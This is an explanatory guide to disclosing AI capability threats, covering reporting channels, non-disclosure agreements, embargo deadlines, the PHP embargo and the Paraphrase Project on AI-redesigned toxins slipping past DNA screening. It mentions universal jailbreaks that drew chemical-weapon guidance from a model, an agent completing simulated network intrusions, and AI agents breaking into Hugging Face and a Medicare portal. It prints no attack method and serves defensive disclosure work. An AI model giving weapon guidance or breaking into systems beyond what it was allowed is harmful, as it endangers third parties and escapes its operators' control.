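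Finders reach the clearinghouse through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs for the government. The law firm Steptoe says anyone can report a vulnerability there, anonymously or by name, and VINCE then refers it to Gold Eagle. VINCE later publishes the vulnerability and the suggested fix, so it is a poor place to describe an attack method that no patch will stop.

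Gold Eagle does not replace older disclosure programmes, and reports of active cyberattacks still go through separate channels. According to legal commentary on the website Mondaq, the 2015 law that protects participating companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Companies should check whether it still applies before relying on it.

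### A single form for AI flaws

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues designed, comes closer to what someone who finds a capability threat needs. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the two years of work behind it. The group had argued for legal protection for researchers and for disclosure rules that cover safety as well as security, and had tried out its ideas with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In 2025 the group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

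Existing reporting forms vary so widely that a common one is clearly needed. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that forms ranged from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on that of MITRE, a US research organisation. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients told the researchers that they need to know whether a finder has already published or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

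FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The third is included because possessing such material, even as evidence, can be a crime. If the answer to it is yes, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. The other answers determine which questions appear next. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

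A contained demonstration has harmed nobody, but a criminal might use what it shows, so the form would probably treat it as a vulnerability report. The finder should explain in the description that there may be nothing to patch. At the end, the tool suggests recipients and produces a machine-readable file. The finder chooses where to send the file and can download it without sending it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FLARE-AI routes reports directly into CERT/CC's process. But when Zhu and colleagues released the tool on 1 July 2026, they described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, which they did not name. For the rest, it produced a list of suggested recipients. A finder should therefore still send the report to each recipient directly, unless the tool confirms delivery.

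### Developers' own channels

No coordinator is responsible for capability reports, so most finders will begin with the developer, which usually has a disclosure channel. In a survey of 264 AI vendors by Piao and colleagues, only 8% of those that provide the underlying models had no channel. The figure for all vendors was 36%, but they included many companies that build applications or data-analysis software.

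A company's reporting channel may not accept capability reports. Only about half of the model providers in the survey mentioned AI vulnerabilities or included AI products in the scope of their policies. The survey's figures for particular kinds of report rest on small numbers. For example, the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from 11 mentions in company policies, of which 3 accepted them. That is enough to show that many policies exclude jailbreaks, but too few to give a precise rate.

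Companies gave Piao and colleagues several reasons for leaving out AI problems. Meta said some cannot be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI said some cannot be fixed directly. Amazon saw no clear effect on the security of its applications. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

Google's argument about the user's own session makes sense if the result is an offensive joke. It is much weaker if the user gets help with a weapon, because the victims would be other people. The difficulty of a complete fix is also a poor reason to refuse reports, since a company can block one method without blocking them all. But Google is right that a team set up to patch software may be the wrong one to judge harmful content. A company could send such reports to a different team.

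Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's other ways to report harmful content. Users can give a response a "thumbs-down" and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. They can also fill in a form about illegal content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither option lets a finder explain a method that would work on many requests.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He says companies listen to his organisation but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. Two people's experiences cannot show how often companies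 ignore reports, but they do suggest that even a well-connected finder should not rely on the developer alone.

Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria that they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to understate problems, since they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Legal scholars have pointed out that companies also have a reason to stay silent, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not show that such a motive explains any particular unanswered email, which may have gone to an understaffed team. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, has made some progress on grading by publishing a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

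Anthropic also runs one channel that avoids most of these problems. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets cyberattack help from its Fable 5 model, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. The finder may tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and covers only one type of problem in one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe Anthropic created it because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

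British officials have supported similar programmes, with reservations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported on a joint blog post in which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The two bodies warned that sorting through reports takes a lot of work and that a bounty does not automatically make a model safer. They advised companies to define what counts as success, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They left open how public such programmes should be and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models, the two questions on which non-disclosure agreements cause the most trouble.

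### The finder's own risks

A finder may have broken the developer's rules just by running the experiment. Terms of service usually forbid attempts to obtain harmful output, and a team that asks a model to break into a network may violate them even if the network is simulated. The developer could close the team's accounts or, in a serious dispute, sue.

A safe harbour is supposed to remove this risk. It is a promise not to act against researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. But the promise normally covers only testing that the policy allows. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, a finder who used one cannot be sure of protection. One company's promise also cannot bind a prosecutor, or another company whose service the finder used. It is safest to get written permission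 before testing. A finder who has already run the experiment should take legal advice before sending the developer a detailed account of it.

Some evidence is risky to hold, whatever the developer has promised. If a model works out classified information about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it may face criminal penalties. A chemist who makes an illegal substance to check a model's instructions may be committing a crime. In such cases the finder should stop and ask the responsible authority how to proceed, because confirming the capability may be more dangerous than leaving it uncertain.

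Non-disclosure agreements can prevent a finder from warning anyone else. OpenAI's agreement for its bounty programme covers all prompts, responses, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear under the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. They also say such agreements could prevent disclosure to governments indefinitely. A finder would have to check separately for each country whether the law requires reporting or limits what a contract can forbid.

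A working jailbreak needs to stay private until the company can block it, but this does not justify a permanent ban on telling a government or another affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality agreements that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but allow a general account of the jailbreak after a fix or a set period. They would also make exceptions for telling government bodies and other companies with the same weakness.

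A finder should ask for these exceptions before signing or submitting anything, because a company has little reason to grant them afterwards. If the company refuses, the finder has to weigh the programme's benefits, which may include payment and quicker attention, against losing every other way to report the threat. Signing may be reasonable if only the developer can fix the threat, but it is a bad choice if the people who most need the warning work somewhere else.

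### A contact list for the worked example

The result of the worked example, 4 successful intrusions in 20 runs, is enough to justify a private warning but not an emergency alert to every company with a network. Before contacting anyone, the team should check the developer's terms and any contract with its own funder or employer. If the developer is American and the team is British, the list might look like this:

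| When | Whom to tell | What they could do | What to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The model's developer | Reproduce the result, look for similar activity by other users, strengthen safeguards | The result and its conditions, then the run records through a secure channel |
| The same day | AISI | Check the result independently and compare it with other models | The same, once AISI has agreed how it will handle the records |
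| After a first check | NCSC | Judge whether the result matters for real networks and warn those who run them | The result, plus the actions that monitoring software might detect |
| After a first check | Developers of comparable models | Run similar tests on their own systems | A summary without the method |
| Only if the agent used an unknown flaw in real software | The software's maintainer, with CERT/CC if several products share the flaw | Write and distribute a patch | Details of the flaw, without the rest of the experiment |
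| At publication | Companies that run networks | Improve monitoring and close common weaknesses | Public advice |

The team tested only one model, so its message to other developers should not suggest that their models can do the same. The makers of the security tools the agent used are not on the list, because the tools worked as intended and a script running the same tools never succeeded.

The first message to the developer could be short:

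> We ran an agent based on your model against a simulated company network with no active defenders. It completed the intrusion in 4 of 20 runs. We have not tested it against a defended network or measured whether it helps human attackers. We are also informing AISI. Please give us a named contact and a secure way to send the run records, and tell us before we send them if you would attach any conditions.

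If the team had used a model with public weights, AISI and NCSC would move to the top of the list. The original developer would still need to know, so it could change its next release.

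## Agreeing on a date for publication

Everyone on the contact list needs to know how long the finder will wait before publishing. A longer embargo gives defenders more time to act, but it also makes it more likely that an attacker will discover the same capability before potential victims have been warned.

It follows that the faster others rediscover a threat, the shorter the useful embargo. A simple model shows why. Suppose there is a chance r each month that some attacker finds the threat independently, so that after t months the chance that no attacker knows about it is (1 − r)^t. While no attacker knows, another month of silence prevents an amount of harm S. Once one does, another month of silence causes an amount of harm C, because potential victims cannot prepare. Silence does more good than harm as long as:

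(1 − r)^t × S > (1 − (1 − r)^t) × C

If S and C are equal, the finder should publish once the chance that an attacker knows reaches one half. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a month, that takes about 13 and a half months. At 20% it takes about three months, and at 50% one month. These rates are invented, and the model ignores what defenders do while the finder waits. It is usually worth waiting another week if a fix is a week away, but if no defender is working on one, waiting only postpones the harm.

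### Why 90 days became too long

Project Zero is a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws. Its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019), so the team began giving vendors 90 days. By July 2025 it had set that deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 without a patch. These figures show that vendors could usually meet the deadline. They don't prove that it made vendors faster, because nobody ran a comparison without deadlines.

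A 90-day wait makes sense if a flaw is likely to stay private that long. Several signs suggest this is now less likely. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports to the company's bug bounty as in 2023, although that count would also rise if people simply sent more reports. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* quotes someone who sorts incoming reports and sees waves of nearly identical ones within days of an AI-assisted discovery. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found flaws that maintainers appeared to have patched before Anthropic reported them, perhaps because another researcher had found them first.

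All this evidence comes from honest finders, who tend to use similar tools on the same popular software. Nobody can count the attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret. But they can use many of the same tools, so it would be unwise to assume they are much slower to find flaws.

AI has also shortened the time between a patch and an attack. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch shows attackers where to find the flaw. The Decoder reports that a researcher used a language model to turn a patch for React, a tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes, which used to take specialists days. Keeping the technical details secret after a patch therefore protects users less than it once did.

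### The new deadlines

Project Zero announced a new rule on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The team calls it "Full X", where X is the number of days between telling the vendor and publishing the technical details. X starts at 90, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and reaches 30 on 3 January 2028.

Under the previous rule, a vendor that released a patch within 90 days got another 30 days before the details came out. Now a patch does not move the date. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) lists three exceptions: flaws that attackers are already using, flaws whose details others have published, and flaws that the vendor asks to have published. Hardware flaws may occasionally get more time. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, got 216 days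 under the old rules.

Anthropic announced its own change three days later. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, mostly with its Claude models. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension. After a patch, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

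The two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. The model above supports this view, because a more severe flaw raises S and C together and leaves the best date unchanged. There is still a practical case for Anthropic's rule. A maintainer with too many reports should fix the most dangerous flaws first, and a shorter deadline for those flaws encourages this.

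OpenAI, by contrast, made its disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because it expected its models to find complex flaws that would take longer to fix (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, the vendor does not respond or act diligently, or the public interest requires it. Open-ended timelines give careful vendors the time they need, but Project Zero's early experience suggests that others will take too long.

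None of these policies sets a date for an outsider who reports a capability threat to the company. Anthropic's policy does not generally cover reports from external researchers. A finder can still use the policies in negotiations, because a company that gives other people 30 days to fix a serious flaw will find it awkward to demand an indefinite embargo for itself.

### A report made on 1 March 2027

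Suppose that Anthropic and Project Zero each report a software flaw to its vendor on 1 March 2027. They would publish the full details on these dates:

| What happens | Anthropic, critical or high severity | Anthropic, other flaws | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 31 March | 15 April | 30 April |
| No patch, and Anthropic grants 14 more days | 14 April | 29 April | 30 April |
| Patch on day 20 (21 March) | About 20 April | About 20 April | 30 April |

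The last row needs explaining because Anthropic aims to share details publicly with defenders when the deadline passes or a patch comes out, whichever is first. It could publish something on 21 March and the full technical details 30 days later. Garrity complained that an earlier version of the policy, which had the same two clauses, sent mixed messages. The clauses are compatible if the first means a summary and the second means the method, but the policy does not specify how much detail a summary can include.

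A prompt patch thus delays Anthropic's full account of a critical flaw by 20 days, which rewards the vendor and gives users time to install the update. Project Zero's date stays the same. Oddly, its new rule gives this vendor more time than the old one, under which the details would have come out on 20 April. A vendor that took 50 days to produce a patch would have less time, with its date moving from 20 May to 30 April. From 2028, under the 30-day deadline, a patch on day 20 will leave users only ten days to install it before the details come out.

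OpenAI's policy sets no publication date for the same report. A finder who wants to avoid arguments should include a calendar date in the first message, along with anything that would change it.

### Whether maintainers can keep up

The vendors that Project Zero consulted had three main objections. They said a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still speeding up their work. They also warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the deadlines, which addresses the first objection but not the second.

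ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix each flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

Anthropic's figures are much less encouraging. On 22 May 2026, its public dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, or about 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, about 12% of those reported (Anthropic, 2026). The comparison with May is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates before the November count (Anthropic, 2026, *About this dashboard*).

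These figures are consistent with Silvanovich's. The dashboard's total includes both old reports and ones that Anthropic had sent days earlier, so it cannot show how many maintainers would miss a 30-day deadline. Project Zero also sends fewer reports and says that it reports only flaws with a demonstrated and substantial effect on security, while Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check. Maintainers can apparently fix a few well-documented flaws in a month, but it is much less clear that they can fix thousands.

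Anthropic has not always enforced its deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November the company gave maintainers 30 more days for overdue flaws of high or critical severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That was probably better for users than publishing them all at once, but vendors will take a deadline less seriously if they expect it to slip. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to promise only what they can deliver, and a finder who sets a deadline should do the same.

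### What happened to the PHP embargo

A 2026 embargo on flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, shows how hard it can be to choose a publication date and keep to it. On 11 August, a researcher at the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a way to exploit PHP. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* says that the repair required major changes to the language's engine. The maintainers planned to release the repair on 22 October. A 30-day deadline counted from the discovery would have expired on 10 September, six weeks before the planned release.

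But the maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years and had not considered it urgent. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A working demonstration led to a fix in ten weeks, with a lot of outside help.

During the embargo the finding was less exclusive than it seemed. Another security company, Wiz, independently found both of the flaws involved, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. (Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with only one of them.)

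Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of how secrecy broke down two days before the planned release. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online, and the maintainers moved the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance, released software containing it more than six hours before the agreed time. This meant attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

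A consultant with no connection to the organisations involved was one of the first people to post the numbers. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he says that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same. A finder can reduce the risk of early publication by stating the embargo at the top of every document and asking recipients to accept it before sending them any details.

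After the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws that affect many products. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need to prepare get early notice. For example, a hosting company might test a temporary defence.
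3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The plan does not specify how long the embargo should last, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and others for their views. The plan calls for reconsidering the date if attackers use the flaw, information leaks, a public patch reveals the problem, or slow repairs increase the danger to users. Telling people in stages limits how many can leak the secret early on, but the PHP embargo failed at the stage when many people had to know.

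### When there is no patch

When there is no patch to wait for, the finder and the defenders have to agree on what the embargo is for. If screening software misses a redesigned toxin, they can wait until screening companies have updated the software, which may take much longer than an ordinary software repair. The Paraphrase Project, in which researchers used AI to redesign toxins and test DNA screening, had a ten-month confidential phase. The parties should decide in advance how well the new software must perform and which companies must update, because waiting for every company would let the slowest one block publication.

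If only one developer's model has the capability, the embargo can last until that developer has deployed better safeguards. The company's announcement that it has done so is weak evidence, so the finder should ask to repeat the original experiment, with some variations, against the new safeguards. Waiting for safeguards makes little sense if people can already download a comparable model.

When no defender can say what they would do with more time, it is better to set a fixed publication date with a review beforehand. At the review, the finder asks each defender what they have done, what remains and when they will finish. A defender has a good case for a short extension if they name a specific measure and a completion date, but not if they say only that the subject is sensitive.

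An embargo that ends when a condition is met still needs a final date. Project Zero often argued with vendors about whether they had really fixed a flaw, and it expects these disputes to become harder to settle as vendors try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. It will still track fixes, but they will no longer determine when it publishes. Judging whether a dozen screening companies were ready would be even harder.

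The case for a fixed date is weaker when publication could do permanent damage. Project Zero could once argue that a missed deadline exposed users only briefly, because a patch usually followed soon. A finder who publishes a method for evading toxin screening cannot count on a quick fix. The agreed date should therefore apply to a description of the result and its conditions, and publication of the method should be decided separately.

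Finders may also worry that another team will publish first and take the credit. A partial solution is to publish a hash, a short code computed from the full report, as Anthropic does for each flaw on its dashboard. The code does not reveal the report, but any later change to the report would change the code. A finder could publish a hash on the day of the first private message and use it later to prove what the team knew then. Announcing publicly that a report exists, as Project Zero tried in 2025, is riskier for a capability threat because the subject alone may reveal too much.

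For the worked example, in which an agent completed 4 of 20 simulated intrusions, a short embargo is enough. AISI has already published the news that a model can complete a long simulated attack, so secrecy about the basic fact would achieve little. The developer still needs time to search its records and improve its safeguards. If the team reported on 1 March 2027, it could write:

> We plan to publish the result and its conditions on 30 April 2027, without the agent's instructions. We will publish sooner if the result leaks or if someone uses the method in a real attack. If you need more time, please tell us by 16 April what you are deploying and when it will be ready. We can wait until 14 May at the latest.

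### When the company's own system breaks in

If a company's AI system breaks into a computer, an embargo on telling the public gives the company no reason to delay telling the computer's owner. Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take for owners to be told.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It published a detailed technical report 37 days later, on 26 August, the same day as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

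The other incident involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI company's system gained access on 18 June, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later.

Comparing the 37 days with the 84 would be misleading, because the public spent the 37 days waiting for a full explanation of an attack that the victim already knew about, while 84 days passed before a government received any notice. Judging whether a company was prompt also requires the date it discovered the access, because it could not have warned anyone before then. After that date, it has little excuse for waiting. Anthropic's policy allows maintainers seven days when attackers are exploiting a flaw because they have to build a fix, but a company can tell a victim about a break-in without building anything.

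## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

After agreeing on a date, the finder still has to decide what the report will contain. A report on a capability threat contains several kinds of information, and a finder can publish some of them without the others. The last column of this table uses the worked example of the simulated intrusion:

| Part of the report | What an attacker gains | What a defender or critic gains | In the worked example |
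|---|---|---|---|
| That the threat exists | Confidence that the effort would not be wasted | A reason to start work on a defence | An agent completed a simulated intrusion |
| Its measured size | A way to compare this method with others | A sense of how urgent the defence is, and figures to check | 4 of 20 runs, against 0 of 20 without the model |
| The general method | A shorter search for a working version | A way to judge whether the test was fair and which defences might work | An agent with ordinary security tools and no active defenders |
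| The working detail | Perhaps everything they need | The means to reproduce the result or build a fix | The agent's instructions and the full run records |

A finder can usually publish the result and its size, outline the method, and restrict access to the working detail, because critics can do much of their work without that detail and attackers gain most from it. Some methods, however, are so simple that a one-sentence description gives them away. And if the working detail is already on a public website, withholding it inconveniences honest readers without stopping attackers.

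Even the fact that a threat exists can be an information hazard. Someone who doesn't know whether an attack is possible has to risk time and money on an attempt that may fail, and a credible report removes that doubt. The report may also give people an idea they would not otherwise have had. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from an industry body of AI developers, calls this an attention hazard.

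Attention hazards probably matter more where attacks are rare. James Diggans of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. A widely read announcement could prompt more people to try. It would probably make less difference to computer networks, which criminals already attack every day. But a finder can rarely keep the existence of a threat private for good, because defenders outside the original group also need to know about it.

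### Why software and biology differ

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves.

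Each part of a publication helps different people. An original insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code mainly helps people with less skill, because experts could write it themselves after reading the paper. Model weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it. Disclosure helps with software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects less.

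Biology can be very different. A paper that explains how to make a dangerous virus may not help anyone develop a vaccine, and for some viruses, such as HIV, researchers failed for decades to develop one. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits human habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People have good reasons to recognise one another by voice, and a software update cannot remove that habit.

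Other researchers had used arguments from software security to defend openness. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published its code. They argued that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study Grover. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2, which OpenAI had partly withheld, to show that withholding it was futile.

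Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments consider only the most capable attackers. A government might build its own Grover, but many less capable groups could not. They also doubted that detection would solve the problem. Grover's team had found that after its detector filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them.

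The paper is a good guide to what a finder should consider, but not a complete test for publication. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge, so research that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing. It also fits some AI threats better than others. When an AI agent attacks a computer network, much of the defence is ordinary patching and monitoring, so the case for disclosure is closer to the case for disclosing software flaws.

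Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about competing teams is more debatable. They tell researchers to disregard the common argument that publication does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is sensible when the other team is hypothetical, since otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. It is less convincing when another team has announced a publication date, because withholding the result then protects people only until that date.

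### The Paraphrase Project

In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools could redesign a known toxin to get past the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. Most of this software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. A protein's sequence is its chain of amino acids, and different chains can fold into much the same shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the redesign to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning.

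Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began with a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer and asked two synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to help test them. The variants passed through the existing filters. Horvitz and Wittmann's technical report is dated 27 October 2023.

They then brought in companies that make screening software and others who could help with a fix. The larger group generated about 76,000 designs for 72 harmful proteins, Science News reports. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions.

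The tools varied in how much they missed. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of them, tested 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin, and his software caught almost none (The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025). eWeek's headline, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, gives the worst case but not the typical one. The team's preprint, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, is more careful and reports that not all the tools could detect such sequences reliably.

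Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the group modelled its response on the computer emergency teams that coordinate software disclosures. Beal asked whom they could safely tell, and the group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. Telling such people adds little danger, so the test is reasonable for choosing collaborators. It would work poorly for deciding whom to warn, since a small synthesis company might need the warning precisely because it could not do the experiment.

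The confidential work on patches lasted ten months. The group distributed the patches to synthesis companies around the world. It published its main paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the first technical report. The paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), reports that the patches greatly improved detection.

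After the patches, the tools flagged an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated more likely to work like the original protein. That average could hide a weak tool. Focusing on these variants makes sense because a toxin that does nothing is not a threat, but it also means the 97% is only as meaningful as the computer's predictions. Science News reported that the software missed about 3% of "variants" but did not mention that the figure covered only those rated more likely to work.

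### What the computer tests could not show

The *Science* study used only computers, so it showed that software would miss certain sequences but not that those sequences would produce working toxins. Making the toxins to find out would have been dangerous and possibly illegal.

Researchers including Horvitz and Wittmann later investigated more safely by redesigning harmless proteins and testing them in a laboratory (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). The new versions had predicted structures similar to the originals, but this did not guarantee that they still worked. The researchers concluded that current design tools could not reliably redesign a protein to evade screening and still work. Testing the designs also took considerable time, skill and money, which an attacker would need too.

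This makes the original threat look smaller, though "reliably" allows for an occasional success, and harmless proteins may not behave exactly like toxins. It does not make the ten months of secrecy a mistake, because in 2023 nobody had done the laboratory work, and the screening software had a real weakness whether or not anyone could yet exploit it.

The team has since tested the patched software against a different tactic, ordering a gene in pieces and assembling them later. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 dangerous sequences, nearly all of them AI redesigns, into about 700,000 fragments. They also made about 170,000 fragments from 1,036 harmless sequences to test whether the tools would let ordinary orders through. A tool that flagged everything would classify about 84% of the sequences correctly, but a synthesis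 company couldn't use it.

To take account of both kinds of error, the study scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences the tool labels correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences the tool misses. The score runs from −1, when every label is wrong, to 1, when every label is right.

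Two of the four tools handled fragments well without changes. Another missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but updated versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues concluded that patched software works against the design tools now in wide use, but warned that it will fail if future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Software that predicts what a protein does, instead of what it looks like, is not yet ready for use.

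The 2026 paper identifies the makers of the four tools only by number. This stops an attacker from looking up the weakest tool, but also stops a synthesis company from using the paper to choose the best one.

The project complicates Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software and biology. The threat was biological, but one defence against it was a computer program that its makers could patch within months. A finder should therefore consider what defences are available, as well as the field the threat comes from. If the same team had found a way to make a virus resist vaccines, they would have had no comparable patch to wait for.

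### Tiered access through IBBIS

The team's data and code could have helped an attacker even after the patches, so the team had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says some of them wanted full transparency so that the work could be reproduced and extended, while others wanted restraint.

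The team chose tiered access, which means sorting material by hazard and releasing the riskier tiers only to vetted people. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs the system. It works as follows:

1. The team sorted its data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
2. A researcher who wants restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it.
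3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
4. An approved researcher signs a usage agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the material, and then receives it.

The arrangement also lets IBBIS declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and administration indefinitely. The endowment matters because requests will keep arriving long after an ordinary research grant has run out, and restricted data may be lost or leaked if nobody can afford to manage it.

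*Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft said that, as far as it knew, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Other finders can cite it as a precedent when a journal insists on publishing all the data, though few could fund an endowment. A university library or a government institute might be a cheaper custodian for a small team.

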